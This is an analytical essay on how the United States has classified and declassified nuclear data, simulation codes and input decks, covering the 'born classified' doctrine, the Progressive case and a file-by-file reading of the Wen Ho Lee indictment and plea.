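Nuclear data were published openly at first. In the National Nuclear Data Center's *A CSEWG Retrospective* (2001), the Brookhaven scientist Norman Holden writes that researchers published more than a hundred papers on fission within about a year of its discovery in 1939. By 1941 many scientists in the United States, Canada and England were withholding their work on it to avoid alerting the enemy. The sudden lack of papers on the most active subject in physics was itself a clue, and the Japanese, at least, noticed it.

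The Department of Energy's *Drawing Back the Curtain of Secrecy* (1999), an earlier edition of the department's list of declassification decisions, shows how nuclear data became public again after the war. In 1946 officials released the nuclear properties of unclassified substances. In 1948 they released most properties of all isotopes but kept back fission data for thorium and heavier elements. By 1950 the main exceptions were the nuclear properties of six isotopes of uranium and plutonium and the neutron absorption of xenon-135 and carbon. In 1959 officials released all nuclear data except some lithium cross sections and any data from weapon tests that would reveal significant information about the explosions. They released the lithium data in 1961. The list's entries on nuclear data show no later release of the weapon-test data.

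Equations of state and opacities took much longer. The 1946 guide had released the theoretical methods for calculating both, on the same condition as other mathematics, but the entries on data and experiments run as follows:

| Year | What officials released |
|---|---|
| 1950 | Experimental equation-of-state studies of elements below number 90, if the methods reveal nothing about weapon applications |
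| 1967 | Equation-of-state studies of all elements, except under conditions that reveal classified information |
| 1972 | Equations of state and opacities of certain materials "not of significance to weapon design" |
| 1983 | Calculated equations of state for certain materials: all those below element 72, and heavier ones only at pressures where the data are not useful for weapon design |
| 1989 | Static data for elements 93 and 94 up to 20 kilobars, and for heavier elements up to 1 megabar |
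| 2006 | Equations of state of actinide monobismuthides |
| 2018 | Equations of state of elements 72 to 89 above 10 megabars |

The Department of Energy's 2001 edition lists the ordinary-temperature and ordinary-pressure physical and chemical properties of uranium, plutonium and most of their alloys and compounds as mostly unclassified. Officials drew the line between classified and unclassified data mainly by element and by pressure.

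The 2006 decision concerns compounds of bismuth with an actinide, one of the heavy elements that include uranium and plutonium. The Department of Energy's *Declassification Determination* covers equation-of-state data for "monobismuthide compounds of an actinide element at any static or dynamic pressure". The only reason it gives is that publication would cause no undue risk. The Federation of American Scientists' *Department of Energy Declassification Decisions* page dates the decision to March 8, 2005, but the department's bulletin putting it into effect refers to "the declassification decision of March 8, 2006". The 2006 date is almost certainly right, because the bulletin is the department's own document and the Federation's page is an index compiled later.

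The same bulletin shows how such a decision reaches a derivative classifier. It adds one topic, marked unclassified, to a joint Department of Energy and Department of Defense guide on weapon science.

The wording of the 2018 decision comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *Energy Dept Issues More Declassification Decisions*, which describes a batch of newly disclosed decisions. The Federation's index lists only one equation-of-state decision from that period, dated April 4, 2018. Ten megabars is nearly three times the pressure at the centre of the Earth.

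The Department of Energy released the batch after a request under the Freedom of Information Act, but withheld parts of three of the seven documents. The department explained in its covering letter that some of the withheld passages would give "insight into the relative sensitivity of still-classified information" or help someone assemble sensitive information from released pieces (Department of Energy, 2021). Fully explaining why one set of pressures is safe to publish might well reveal why another is not. This is probably why the public record of these tables consists mostly of one-line entries.

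### Open programs that read the tables

Keeping numbers separate from the program that uses them was once unusual. Brown writes that by 1960 many collections of nuclear data existed in different formats, and programmers had often written the numbers directly into their codes. In 1963 a committee met at Hanford, in Washington State, to sort out the formats. According to the National Nuclear Data Center, it concluded that a standard format should link the data libraries to the programs that process them. The participants wanted to exchange data more easily, but the separation also helps the people who decide what to classify. Separating fitted constants from a program would help them in the same way.

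Los Alamos has made the same separation for equations of state. It publishes singularity-eos, an open-source library that a solver can call to get a pressure. The library has formulas for simple materials and can also read tables from SESAME, the laboratory's collection of equations of state and other material properties. It can use another Los Alamos program, EOSPAC, to find the right table entries and interpolate between them. The library's source code contains a faster and more careful version of the calculation with density 1.5 and energy 6, but not the SESAME tables, which users have to obtain separately.

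Outside researchers have used unclassified SESAME tables for decades, and papers on shock waves in metals or collisions between planets routinely cite them. But a laboratory could store a classified table in the same format, so the format does not determine whether a file is classified. A single table for a heavy element such as gold (atomic number 79) may cover a very wide range of pressures, and under the 1983 entry a classifier would have to decide which rows were useful for weapon design. If some were, the whole file would be classified, although the laboratory could publish a shortened version. The data files in the Wen Ho Lee case also had mixed classification status.

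Results can be classified even when the code that reads the table is open. Someone with access to a solver and a classified table could run a series of cells, each with a different density and energy, and record the pressures. The output would be a copy of the table, which is why the public list of topics on codes also covers results that reveal classified material properties.

### Why cross sections came out first

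Civil need is the obvious explanation. Nobody can design a power reactor without cross sections, and the 1948 guide said that its entries on reactor theory should release only what was particularly valuable for teaching the principles of reactors and describing their use in research. CSEWG began in 1966 because, according to Holden, the Atomic Energy Commission's reactor division wanted to give designers a reference set of data. The government had already released the data by then, which made CSEWG's library possible, so the library cannot have been the reason for the release.

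The exceptions of 1950 included data on xenon-135, which builds up in a running reactor and absorbs neutrons very strongly, and on carbon, which, as graphite, slows neutrons down in some reactors. Officials withheld these data because they were needed for reactors, and the important reactors at the time were making plutonium for weapons. Nine years later, their usefulness for reactors was a reason to publish them, because a civilian industry now wanted the data.

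If civil need had been the only consideration, officials would also have declassified the opacity tables early, because astronomers badly need them to calculate the size and brightness of stars. Energy from the centre of the Sun travels most of the way out as radiation, and the opacity of the gas controls how quickly it escapes. Stars consist mostly of hydrogen and helium, and the heavier elements that matter most for their opacity go up to about iron, element 26. A boundary at element 72, like the one officials drew for calculated equations of state in 1983, would therefore give astronomers nearly everything they want. In the early 1990s physicists at Livermore published a set of opacity tables called OPAL, which astronomers still use in models of stars.

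Fusion researchers' needs are harder to meet. In 1959 officials declassified all information on controlled thermonuclear reactors, but later experiments in inertial confinement fusion, which use lasers to compress small capsules of fuel, produce hot, dense matter of the kind that the tables describe. In many of these experiments the capsule sits inside a small gold container, and gold is in the range of elements covered by the 2018 decision. The department also declassified output from LASNEX, a Livermore code that simulates this kind of fusion, on the same day in April 2018, according to the Federation of American Scientists' index. The shared date suggests that fusion research prompted both decisions, but the published wording does not confirm it.

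Another explanation is the 1997 review group's point that others can find facts of nature for themselves. This fits cross sections well, because many laboratories have had a small sample and an accelerator or research reactor to test it with. By the 1950s the United States could not have kept such data secret for long. The explanation also fits the 1989 decision, which released static data for neptunium and plutonium only at fairly modest pressures. It fits the 2018 decision less well, because pressures above 10 megabars are among the hardest to reach. But large lasers can now reach them in unclassified experiments. Others may also be able to calculate the data reliably, because theory gets easier at very high pressures, where the electrons behave more like a simple gas and the chemical differences between elements matter less.

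Some data depend on weapon tests, which explains the 1959 exception. A cross section deduced from a test, like a normalized code, might reveal how the device had performed. The published entries on equations of state for 1972 and 1983 are about whether the data are significant or useful for designing weapons. They apply equally to a table calculated from pure theory, so dependence on tests does not explain most of the boundary for equations of state.

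Usefulness for weapons cannot be the only criterion for classification either, since plutonium cross sections are useful for weapons and anybody can download them. An entire industry needed the cross sections and laboratories in many countries could measure them, so secrecy would have greatly hindered that industry and protected little. The equation of state of a heavy metal at extreme pressure, however, long had few civilian users, and few outsiders could have worked it out for themselves. Both groups have been growing as fusion experiments grow, and the boundary of what is classified has moved with them, but slowly. The 1983 decision on the heavier elements and the one in 2018 were 35 years apart.

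## Input decks

The input deck for a real weapon specifies its dimensions, materials and starting conditions, much of the same information as an engineering drawing. Because these details are themselves weapon design, officials rarely have to ask which of them would be useful for designing weapons, as they do with the rows of a data table.

Unlike a calibration constant, which is of little use without its solver, the deck also keeps its meaning outside the program it was written for. A physicist can read it without running any code, and a programmer can translate it into another program's format while preserving every dimension.

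The public list of weapon topics classifies descriptions of the arrangement, masses, shapes and dimensions of materials suitable for use in nuclear weapons, "with no exception even for primitive or obsolete weapons". The dimensions it releases for stockpile weapons are ones that anybody could measure from the outside.

### One solver and three decks

Suppose a researcher wants to know how many neutrons leak out of an object each second. She runs an open-source neutron transport program, such as OpenMC, with the ENDF library on three decks. The first describes a published safety benchmark, the second an imaginary warhead from an academic article, and the third a weapon in the US stockpile. She would need a security clearance and a classified computer to run the third.

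| | Benchmark | Imaginary warhead | Stockpile weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input deck | Unclassified | Disputed | Classified |
| Solver | Unclassified | Unclassified | Unclassified, but official confirmation that it is useful for weapon design would be classified |
| ENDF data | Unclassified | Unclassified | Unclassified |
| Results | Unclassified | Depends on the deck | Classified if they reveal classified facts about the weapon |

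The benchmark comes from the *International Handbook of Evaluated Criticality Safety Benchmark Experiments*. The Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, publishes it so that people who handle nuclear material can test the calculations they use to prevent accidental chain reactions. The handbook's entry for Jezebel, the plutonium assembly that evaluators used to adjust ENDF, gives its precise dimensions and the composition of its metal, so a deck can describe a plutonium assembly precisely without being classified. Jezebel was a laboratory experiment, and its description has long been public.

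The deck for the stockpile weapon has the same kinds of lines, but they describe a real design. The copies of OpenMC and ENDF on the classified computer are identical to the public ones and stay unclassified. The results need review. A single neutron count might reveal little, because many different objects could produce it, but a detailed radiation spectrum could reveal which materials are inside. For this reason, arms-control researchers have designed "information barriers", devices that measure a warhead but show inspectors only a yes or a no.

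The most complete decks may also get extra protection. Sigma categories limit which cleared people may see particular kinds of weapon data, and in 2011 the Department of Energy created Sigma 18 for complete designs of past and present US weapons. According to the Department of Defense (2020), Sigma 18 covers information that would help a country make a credible weapon based on a proven, certified or endorsed US one, "without nuclear testing or with minimal research and development". Nobody has proven or certified the imaginary warhead, so it would not belong in Sigma 18 even if it were classified. The Department of Energy's *DOE O 452.8A* (2026) lists Sigma 14, 15 and 20 but not 18 in its rule on reviewing old weapon data, so the department may since have changed how it handles complete designs.

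### The imaginary warhead and the "born classified" doctrine

The imaginary warhead comes from a 1990 article in *Science & Global Security* by Steve Fetter and other American and Soviet scientists. They wanted to know whether inspectors with radiation detectors could find nuclear warheads. Real designs were secret, so they made up simplified ones.

Nobody has built these warheads, but the Atomic Energy Act covers "all data" about the design of atomic weapons, with no exception for weapons that don't exist or for authors who have never worked for the government. Read literally, the Act made the models Restricted Data as soon as somebody thought of them, which is what "born classified" means.

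*The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a report by the House Committee on Government Operations, examines the doctrine and includes a history by Richard Hewlett, the Department of Energy's chief historian. The first draft of the 1946 Act, which Senator Brien McMahon introduced in December 1945, would have made the free circulation of basic science the rule and let the government restrict only related technical information. After news of Soviet spying early in 1946, McMahon's committee dropped that distinction. It put all data on weapons, fissionable material and nuclear power into one category, which was secret from the start unless the new Atomic Energy Commission released it. Hewlett writes that the Commission applied this even to information generated "in the mind of a private citizen working in his own home".

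It is doubtful whether Congress intended this. The Secretary of War had told McMahon's committee that the Espionage Act did not stop people from sharing military information that private persons had discovered themselves, so the legislators at least knew about the gap. In 1947 the Attorney General thought the new Act did cover private work, but he suggested that Congress could remove any doubt by adding words such as "whatever the source or origin". Congress never added them.

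The question was mostly theoretical while the Commission controlled the research through contracts and access agreements. Then, in 1960, several companies became interested in gas centrifuges for enriching uranium. From 1964 to 1969 the Commission tried to write a regulation for private Restricted Data, and the House Committee on Government Operations records the objections:

- Wayne Barrett, a Justice Department lawyer, thought in 1965 that Congress would have said so explicitly if it had meant to take such a drastic step. He read the Commission's power to make protective rules as limited to data that people received through activities under the Act.
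- The New York City Bar Association argued in 1967 that the question of private data had not come before Congress in 1946 or 1954, because significant private research began only later. It called the lack of an explicit limit in the definition "fragile support" for restricting private individuals. It also thought the regulation would violate the constitutional rights to free speech and due process.
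- The American Civil Liberties Union called the regulation a prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before publication.
- Harold Green, a law professor who had been a Commission attorney, accepted that the Act gave the Commission this authority but doubted that using it would be constitutional or practical.

The Commission never issued the regulation, but it classified at least one private design. In July 1970 the physicist Keith Brueckner applied for a patent on fuel pellets for laser fusion. His application was Restricted Data until 1974, when officials declassified it under a classification guide, although the pellets had not changed.

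Earlier critics of the doctrine mainly wanted to exempt reactor technology from it. In 1956 a panel chaired by Robert McKinney recommended limiting the doctrine to the design, manufacture and use of weapons, so the imaginary warhead would still have been born classified. The bar association's objections would make a stronger case for exempting the warhead, because they concern who created the information, whatever its subject.

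The courts came close to deciding the question in 1979. The magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how hydrogen bombs work, and the government asked a federal judge to stop it. The government argued that the Act's ban applied equally to information that was born classified, and did not claim that Morland had seen classified documents. Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction and found the Act neither vague nor too broad, but he did not rule expressly on the doctrine. In September, before the appeal court had decided, a Wisconsin newspaper published a letter containing much the same information, and the government dropped the case. A year later it said it would not prosecute anyone.

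The Department of Energy told the committee that the doctrine was as vital in an age of proliferation and terrorism as it had been after the war. The department had at least persuaded a judge to issue an injunction. Representative Paul McCloskey asked whether its key weapon was the threat of using the law, rather than the law itself, and one of the department's lawyers replied that this "may very well be true". McCloskey suggested that the department was holding the threat over scientists because it could not convict anybody if a court tested the law. The lawyer answered that this might be a consequence, but was not a deliberate policy. To convict a private citizen, prosecutors would have to show that the person intended to injure the United States or help another country, or had reason to believe that the information would be used that way. Department witnesses also said that no statute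 forbids merely possessing Restricted Data. The committee withheld judgment because it had not yet received court documents released under the settlement.

The current rules are more cautious than the doctrine. The Code of Federal Regulations requires the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy to decide personally, and in writing, whether information generated privately in the United States is Restricted Data. The department must then publish a notice, but *Can information generated by private entities*, in the same code, allows the notice to omit all details. In 2001 the department used this power to classify information about SILEX, a laser process for enriching uranium that an Australian company had developed.

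The regulation's wording has also changed. *Privately generated restricted data* in the 2013 Code of Federal Regulations said that the department "may classify RD which is privately generated", as if the information were Restricted Data before anyone decided. The current text says that the department may classify privately generated information as Restricted Data, which sounds more as if the decision creates the status. But a regulation cannot narrow the Act's definition, so the conflict remains. The imaginary warhead is unclassified under the regulation unless one of two officials decides otherwise, but under a literal reading of the Act it has been Restricted Data since it was invented. In practice, the article has been openly available for decades.

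By contrast, someone who works at a weapons laboratory may have to submit a deck for review if she copies the published model into it. If she makes up a warhead instead, calling it hypothetical doesn't help much, because she may unknowingly make it resemble real designs she has seen.

### Test problems and altered designs

Programmers test solvers on small standard problems. Anyone may use the shock tube problem, but weapons programmers also need tests that resemble their real work, and an easy way to make one is to simplify a real deck. The Lee indictment in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico lists some test problems as Secret Restricted Data and others as unclassified, so calling a deck a test problem does not determine whether it is classified. A derivative classifier has to work out how much of the original design remains in the simplified deck.

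Changing the scale of an input deck leaves much of its information intact. If a programmer doubles the length of the shock tube and runs the simulation for twice as long, to time 0.4, the waves have the same shape, stretched to twice the length. The new deck hides the tube's true length but still shows that the pressure on the left is ten times the pressure on the right. In a deck with many parts, rescaling would preserve all the proportions, so a reader who learned one true length could calculate the others.

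Random changes have a different weakness. Suppose a laboratory hides a length of 1.000 by altering it at random by up to 5 percent. A reader who knows the method and sees 1.03 can tell that the true length is between about 0.98 and 1.08. The 1948 guide warned about such narrow ranges. If the laboratory releases a newly altered version each time somebody asks, the reader can also average the versions. The average of a hundred would typically be within about 0.3 percent of the true length.

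Part 1045 gives no percentage at which an altered design stops being the original. The classifier has to judge what a reader could infer from the altered version, which depends on what else the reader knows. A test problem built from scratch, such as the Sedov blast in LULESH, is safer, but it may not exercise the parts of the solver that the programmers are worried about.

### Decks that are sensitive by association

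Some decks are harmless until somebody connects them with a particular weapon or code, which is called classification by association. If a weapon designer added the comment "close to the real thing" to the deck for the imaginary warhead, every dimension would still match the published article, but the deck would now contain a statement about a real weapon. Naming the file after a weapon could have the same effect.

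Something similar happened in the *Progressive* case. To get the injunction, the government filed sworn statements from Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, and Jack Rosengren, a weapons expert. Brown wrote that Morland's article correctly described the general principles of a thermonuclear weapon. Rosengren wrote that it went further than any other publication in identifying the design used in US weapons. Until then, readers could only guess whether Morland was right. Physicists at Livermore and Argonne National Laboratory told the House Committee on Government Operations that these statements should themselves have been classified. The Department of Energy had determined that Rosengren's statement was unclassified.

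A deck can also reveal something about its solver. If the shock-tube deck had the line "drag: 0.04", anyone could see that the solver had an adjustable drag term. The deck would still describe a tube of air, but a deck with dozens of such options also partly describes the code, and the public list classifies every description of a weapons code except its name. The laboratory could still publish the shock-tube problem by rewriting the deck for an open solver and leaving those options out.

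## How the Wen Ho Lee files were classified, part by part

The 1999 indictment of Wen Ho Lee is the best public record of how officials classified the parts of real weapons codes. It lists archives of solvers, data and input decks (the files that describe weapon designs), with a classification level for each archive. Several archives contained source code but no input deck, and all of those were Secret or Confidential, so officials classified source code as well as weapon designs. The list is weaker evidence of why each file had its level, because the Department of Energy assigned the levels only after Los Alamos had fired Lee, and the case ended before a trial could test them.

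### The nineteen archives

Lee worked in X Division, which designs thermonuclear weapons at Los Alamos. According to the indictment filed in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico, he collected files on the laboratory's secure computers in 1993 and 1994, packed them into archives (single files that each hold many others) and moved them to the open part of the network. The indictment describes 19 archives in a few sentences each. All were Restricted Data, 15 at the Secret level and 4 at the Confidential level:

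| Main contents | Secret | Confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Files 1, 10, 13, 14 and 16 | Files 8 and 11 |
| Material and nuclear data | Files 5, 7 and 19 | None |
| Input decks, shapes and descriptions of weapons | Files 3, 6, 9 and 17 | File 15 |
| Source code together with decks, data or both | Files 2, 4 and 18 | None |
| Images from simulations | None | File 12 |

A thermonuclear weapon has two stages, a primary and a secondary, and most of the codes simulate one or the other. The indictment identifies each code by a letter and briefly describes what it does. The department's public list of topics does the opposite, releasing the names of weapons codes and classifying the descriptions. Prosecutors had to describe the files to charge anyone with taking them, and leaving out the names probably kept readers from connecting the descriptions with particular programs.

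File 1 is the clearest case of secret source code. It contained the latest version of Code A, which is used to design secondaries, and the routines that Code A uses to look up opacities. The archive was Secret even though the indictment mentions no input deck in it. File 2 contained a version of Code A for ordinary workstations, with some of the physics left out. That archive was also Secret, but it included decks for Secret test problems, so its classification doesn't show whether the reduced version of the code was Secret on its own.

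The common summary fits Code H better. This code can be used to study the implosion of a primary. The two archives of its source code were only Confidential, while File 9, which held four decks for it, was Secret. However, File 9 also held decks for two other programs, and any of the six decks could have made the archive Secret. But a deck in File 17 for a class of primaries was Confidential on its own, a lower level than that of the archive with Code A. The levels therefore don't support a general rule that decks are more sensitive than solvers.

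File 16 contained the whole of Code K, which calculates the energy released by a primary. The indictment says that Code K has "normalization factors to actual experimentally tested weapons systems". These are calibration constants, and this is the most specific public confirmation that a particular weapons code contained them. The indictment does not establish whether the constants made Code K Secret. Code H was Confidential and its description mentions no constants, but the two codes do different jobs. The indictment mentions none in Code A either, but prosecutors had no need to list everything in a file, so Code A may have had them.

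One program, Code C, fits the common summary almost perfectly. It compares the results of bomb tests with calculated predictions. File 4 included its complete source code, which was unclassified. A tape that Lee made later, which was Secret, held an input file for Code C with experimental data and simulation results for a specific modern primary. Someone with only the source code would have the program for making the comparison but no weapon data to use in it.

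File 5 held both classified and unclassified equations of state and opacities, all in plain text that any computer can read. File 7 held classified tables of both kinds together with neutron cross sections. The indictment does not give the cross sections a separate classification, which would be consistent with the government having released nearly all neutron cross-section data by 1961. Files 13 and 14 were archives classified as Secret, but File 13 included unclassified routines for reading equation-of-state and opacity tables, and File 14 included some unclassified utility programs. Both archives also contained Code G, which simulates radiation transport.

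### Archives with only a few classified files

An archive takes the highest level of anything inside it, so the indictment's list makes the collection look more uniformly secret than it was. For three archives the indictment counts the unclassified contents:

| Archive | Level | Files inside | Unclassified | What was classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File 12 | Confidential | 25 | 22 | Three images from simulations of a primary |
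| File 15 | Confidential | 55 | 42 | Shapes and yield calculations for a class of primaries |
| File 17 | Secret | 12 | 10 | One Confidential deck and one Secret description |

About 80 percent of the files in these three archives were unclassified. One file out of twelve was enough to make File 17 Secret. File 10 is a more extreme case, because one of its 20 components was a copy of File 1, which alone would have made the archive Secret. The other components included libraries for managing memory and drawing graphics, some of which may have been unclassified on their own.

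The three images in File 12 were results, and the description mentions no solver or deck with them. They are an example of the rule that output is classified when it reveals something classified about the object. File 15 also shows how much classification depends on the subject. Its 42 unclassified files included shapes and simulations of explosively formed penetrators, which are conventional weapons, while the shapes of primaries in the same archive were Restricted Data.

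### The tapes

Lee copied most of the archives onto portable tape cartridges. Tape H is the most interesting for classification because it held Files 2, 3 and 7, which together contained a working version of Code A, eight decks for Code A, and tables of material and nuclear data. Under the association rule, such a combination can merit a higher level than its parts. The indictment gives Tape H no higher level and describes all the tapes only as containing Restricted Data at the Secret or Confidential level.

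In 1997 Lee made another tape, Tape N, directly from the secure system. It contained the current version of Code B, the most up-to-date code for designing primaries, with its supporting libraries. It also held a deck for a specific modern primary, another input file for comparing results with implosion experiments, and the input file for Code C. The last item was an equation-of-state table made that year for a material used in a specific design. The table's link to that design could be sensitive even if its numbers were not, but the indictment lists the whole tape as Secret without giving the table its own level.

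The indictment is inconsistent about two of the other tapes. Its general description puts File 16, with the normalized Code K, on Tapes F and G, but the later charges put File 15 there. The charges are probably right, because they describe the file as Confidential, which fits File 15 but not File 16. If they are, Code K was on only one of the tapes.

### "Protect as Restricted Data"

When Lee copied the files, nobody had reviewed them individually to decide whether they were classified. *Renewed Motion of Dr. Wen Ho Lee for Pretrial Release* (Holscher, Cline and Hollander, 2000), filed by his lawyers, cites a government exhibit that listed all 19 archives as PARD, or "Protect as Restricted Data". PARD was not a classification level but a handling rule for computer material that had not had a classification review.

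The Atomic Energy Commission had created PARD to deal with paper. *Lee Data Constraints Unclear* (Hoffman, 2000) describes weapons scientists in the 1960s and 1970s filling several boxes a week with printouts. Bob Clark, a physicist who had worked on the codes, told Hoffman there were not enough safes for it all. The boxes piled up in the corridors until they became a fire hazard, and guards began collecting them every week for burning.

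If the shock-tube solver printed the density, velocity and pressure in 100 cells for each of 1,000 time steps, one run would produce 300,000 numbers. In a weapons calculation, a few of those numbers might be secret, and a reviewer would have to find them among the rest. The Department of Energy's 1995 definition, which Lee's lawyers quoted, described PARD as computer-generated data that were "not readily recognized as classified or unclassified" because there was so much output and so little of it was potentially classified.

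The rules for PARD were looser than those for classified documents. Broad (2000), in *Files in Question in Los Alamos Case Were Reclassified*, reports that scientists could leave PARD material on their desks overnight and did not have to keep records of its disposal. They still had to keep it in secure areas and could not move it to unsecured computers. The laboratory's computers ranked files by number:

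| Label | Rank |
|---|---|
| Secret Restricted Data | 9 |
| Confidential Restricted Data | 6 |
| PARD | 5 |
| Unclassified | 3 |

The definition fits Lee's files badly. Source code and input decks are not output, and a deck is usually short, and most of its lines describe the object. Ray Holmer, a computer security official at the Department of Energy, told Hoffman that the department had meant PARD for paper and that people had "migrated it inappropriately to magnetic media". Clark said that scientists did not put the label on anything "really secret". The files may have contained little that was secret, but more likely, at least for the decks, Los Alamos had been using the label for things it was never meant to cover. According to Broad, both sides agreed that the material contained nuclear secrets.

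### Were the files classified when Lee copied them?

Holmer said the department knew the files were classified because they came from a classified computer, where everything counted as classified until a review showed otherwise. But he also said, "Legally, we can't call it classified until it's undergone a classification review."

The Atomic Energy Act supports the government here, because it makes information Restricted Data from its inception. On that reading, the files, including a deck with the dimensions of a weapon, were already Restricted Data before the reviewers recognized them as such in 1999. The Congressional Research Service's *China* describes the information as "not classified at the time," which is true of the formal review but too simple as a statement of law.

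Holmer's argument from the computer is weaker. The secure system at Los Alamos also allowed unclassified work, and reviewers later found dozens of unclassified files in Lee's archives. Treating everything on the system as classified until review was a sensible precaution, but it did not show what any particular file contained.

PARD probably mattered more to the question of Lee's intent. Thirty-nine of the 59 charges carried a possible life sentence, and for those the prosecutors had to prove both that the documents involved Restricted Data and that Lee meant to harm the United States or help another country. A jury might have hesitated to infer that intent from how he handled files that his own laboratory ranked just above unclassified. But Hoffman notes that Lee appeared to have relabelled the files as unclassified so that the network would let him move them, which PARD did not permit either.

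Holscher and colleagues also noted that the department eventually chose levels below Top Secret for all the files. If the files really amounted to a complete capability to design nuclear weapons, the lawyers argued, the department's own definitions would have required Top Secret. This was a fair objection to the prosecution's language, but it doesn't settle how sensitive the collection was. The department classified each archive separately, and the prosecution's strongest claims were about what someone could do with all of them together. The indictment also describes Secret as the highest level in routine use in X Division, so an archive of everyday working files would rarely have been marked higher.

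Officials, on the other hand, sometimes exaggerated how highly the files were classified. One told Broad he was fairly confident that nobody would rate the downloaded data below Secret Restricted Data, even though the indictment four months earlier had rated four of the archives Confidential.

### Where the experts thought the secret lay

Stephen Younger, who ran the nuclear weapons programme at Los Alamos, gave the prosecution's best-known testimony at a bail hearing on December 13, 1999. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001) quotes him as saying that the codes, their databases and the input file could "change the global strategic balance" in the wrong hands if "combined with someone that knew how to use them".

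Younger attributed the danger to the combination of files, as in classification by association. His testimony is therefore poor evidence about any one part. Even if the whole set could change the strategic balance, Code H or a table of opacities might not do so alone.

In the Senate Intelligence Committee's *The Wen Ho Lee Matter* (2001), Senator Richard Shelby quotes Paul Robinson, the director of Sandia National Laboratory, as calling the collection a portfolio for designing anything from a simple terrorist weapon to the best the United States could make. A senior Energy Department official told the Los Angeles Times (*Nuke Secrets Deemed Vital to Scientist's Case*) that the files were "the complete diary of everything that led to the blueprints". A reader could see from them why designers had used one material and not another. On this view, much of the secret was in the designers' choices,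 which would stay secret even if every equation and number had a public source. The 1997 review group had the same concern about special combinations of methods.

The defence denied that there was much of a secret at all. In a court filing, Lee (2000), in *Memorandum Concerning the Use, Relevance, and Admissibility of the Information*, offered to prove that virtually all the information was in the open literature or could be readily derived from it. He also argued that:

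- some of the codes had flaws that reduced their usefulness;
- the files were hard to understand without user manuals, and he had copied none;
- the decks left out many details needed to design and manufacture a weapon, and the real blueprints had stayed in the laboratory's vaults.

As the point about blueprints shows, a deck may not be a complete design. It contains what the solver needs, which can be much less than a factory needs. But a deck with too little detail for manufacturing can still reveal classified dimensions, so the point is more relevant to the harm from a leak than to whether the deck was classified.

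"Derivable" is also a weaker claim than "published", because a physicist who can derive an equation from public sources still has to derive it and decide whether to trust the result. Calibration constants are even harder to obtain, because nobody can derive the result of a nuclear test from a textbook. Lee did assert that the information from the Nevada Test Site in the codes was widely published. If he was right, even the test results in the codes were less secret than the department believed, but his claim can't be checked from the public record.

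The defence's most important witness was John Richter, a former weapons designer and intelligence official at Los Alamos. In August 2000 he told the court that perhaps 99 percent of the information was already public (Los Angeles Times, 2000). He also testified that the files would have "no deleterious effect at all" on the strategic balance (News On 6, 2000).

The 99 percent figure is less decisive than it sounds. *FBI uses computer forensics in case against Lee* (Daté, 2000) puts the transfer at 806 megabytes, and the government put it at about 400,000 pages. If Richter meant 99 percent by volume, the remaining 1 percent would be about 8 megabytes, or 4,000 pages, which is enough for a great many input decks. Younger and Richter could both have been roughly right about the contents and still have disagreed about the danger.

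Richter explained where he would put the remaining secrets after the case was over. In a statement to a Senate subcommittee on October 3, 2000, Richter (2000), in *Opening Statement of Dr. John Richter*, ranked the three parts:

| Part | Richter's view | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| Source codes | "Very slightly classified" | They describe physics that goes back as far as the 17th century |
| Material properties | Classified | They cover heavy elements such as plutonium |
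| Input decks | "Truly classified" | They describe actual US weapons in numbers |

Richter's statement is close to the common summary, and it deserves some weight because he had designed weapons. But it doesn't match the department's classification levels. Code A was Secret, not slightly classified, and so was Code K. The argument that the physics is old holds for the conservation laws, but the constants in Code K came from weapons tests. Richter may have thought that such constants had little value outside the code, which would be reasonable, but he does not discuss them in his statement.

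He did not think that even the decks were very dangerous. He compared them to part of a recipe, which is of limited use without a kitchen, ingredients and skill, and he doubted that another nuclear power would want to copy American designs. Two other veterans supported him in declarations that Holscher and colleagues filed. Walter Goad, a retired Los Alamos scientist, thought that only a group already deeply engaged in weapon design could benefit from the tapes. Harold Agnew, a former director of the laboratory, said in a radio interview that there were no scientific secrets and that the only real secrets were in how to make things, which would mean that the most valuable secrets were not in the simulation files.

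Reno and Freeh (2000), in *Statement for the Record*, objected to this testimony, telling Congress that the defence's experts had conceded that they had not reviewed the tapes. Janet Reno was the Attorney General and Louis Freeh the director of the FBI, so they were defending their own case, but the objection is serious, especially where the details matter most. An expert can know from experience that hydrodynamics is public, but not whether a particular file has a fitted constant on line 9,000.

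The government's account of the parts was not entirely consistent. A chart in *Nuclear Weapons Restricted Data Downloaded by Dr. Lee onto Portable Tapes*, which accompanied the testimony (Reno and Freeh, 2000), lists libraries of nuclear test results among the data files. The indictment's glossary describes data files as properties of materials, and its file descriptions mention test results for Code C, Code K and Tape N, but not for the archives of data files. Test data could well have been in several places, so removing one kind of file might not have removed all the test data.

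### The ruling on evidence and the guilty plea

A trial would have had to examine these claims file by file. On August 1, 2000, Judge James Parker ruled on which classified evidence was relevant to Lee's defence. In *Court Determinations and Order on First Notice of Dr. Wen Ho Lee* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico, 2000), he found that earlier publications, alleged flaws in the codes, the comparison between decks and blueprints, and the test-site data were all relevant. He did not decide whether the defence was right about any of them.

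According to the order, the two sides also agreed on when a publication could help show that information was not related to the national defence. For the 20 charges under the Espionage Act, it could do so only if the US government or a national laboratory had approved it. A correct guess published by an independent physicist would not count. This fits the department's "no comment" policy on the open literature.

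Reno and Freeh said the ruling would have exposed extremely sensitive information at a public trial. They gave this as one reason for accepting a plea agreement, but said their main reason was to find out what had happened to seven missing tapes. Lee's lawyers maintained that he had destroyed the tapes. The FBI found no direct evidence that he had passed classified information to a foreign government.

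On September 13, 2000, Lee pleaded guilty to one charge, the unlawful retention of Tape L. The *Transcript of Proceedings* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico, 2000) records his statement that he had copied File 14 onto the tape and knew he was not permitted to have it outside X Division. The plea agreement set his sentence at the 278 days he had already spent in custody and provided for the dismissal of the other 58 charges. Parker apologized to Lee for the conditions of his detention and said that he himself had been led astray by the executive branch.

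File 14 held the source code for Code G, its libraries, some unclassified utilities and a program for linking Code G with Code A. So the only conviction in the case was for keeping source code, the part that Richter considered very slightly classified. The charge described the material on the tape as Restricted Data, but Lee stated only that File 14 related to the national defence. He did not have to admit that it was Secret, and nobody had to prove which of its contents justified that level.

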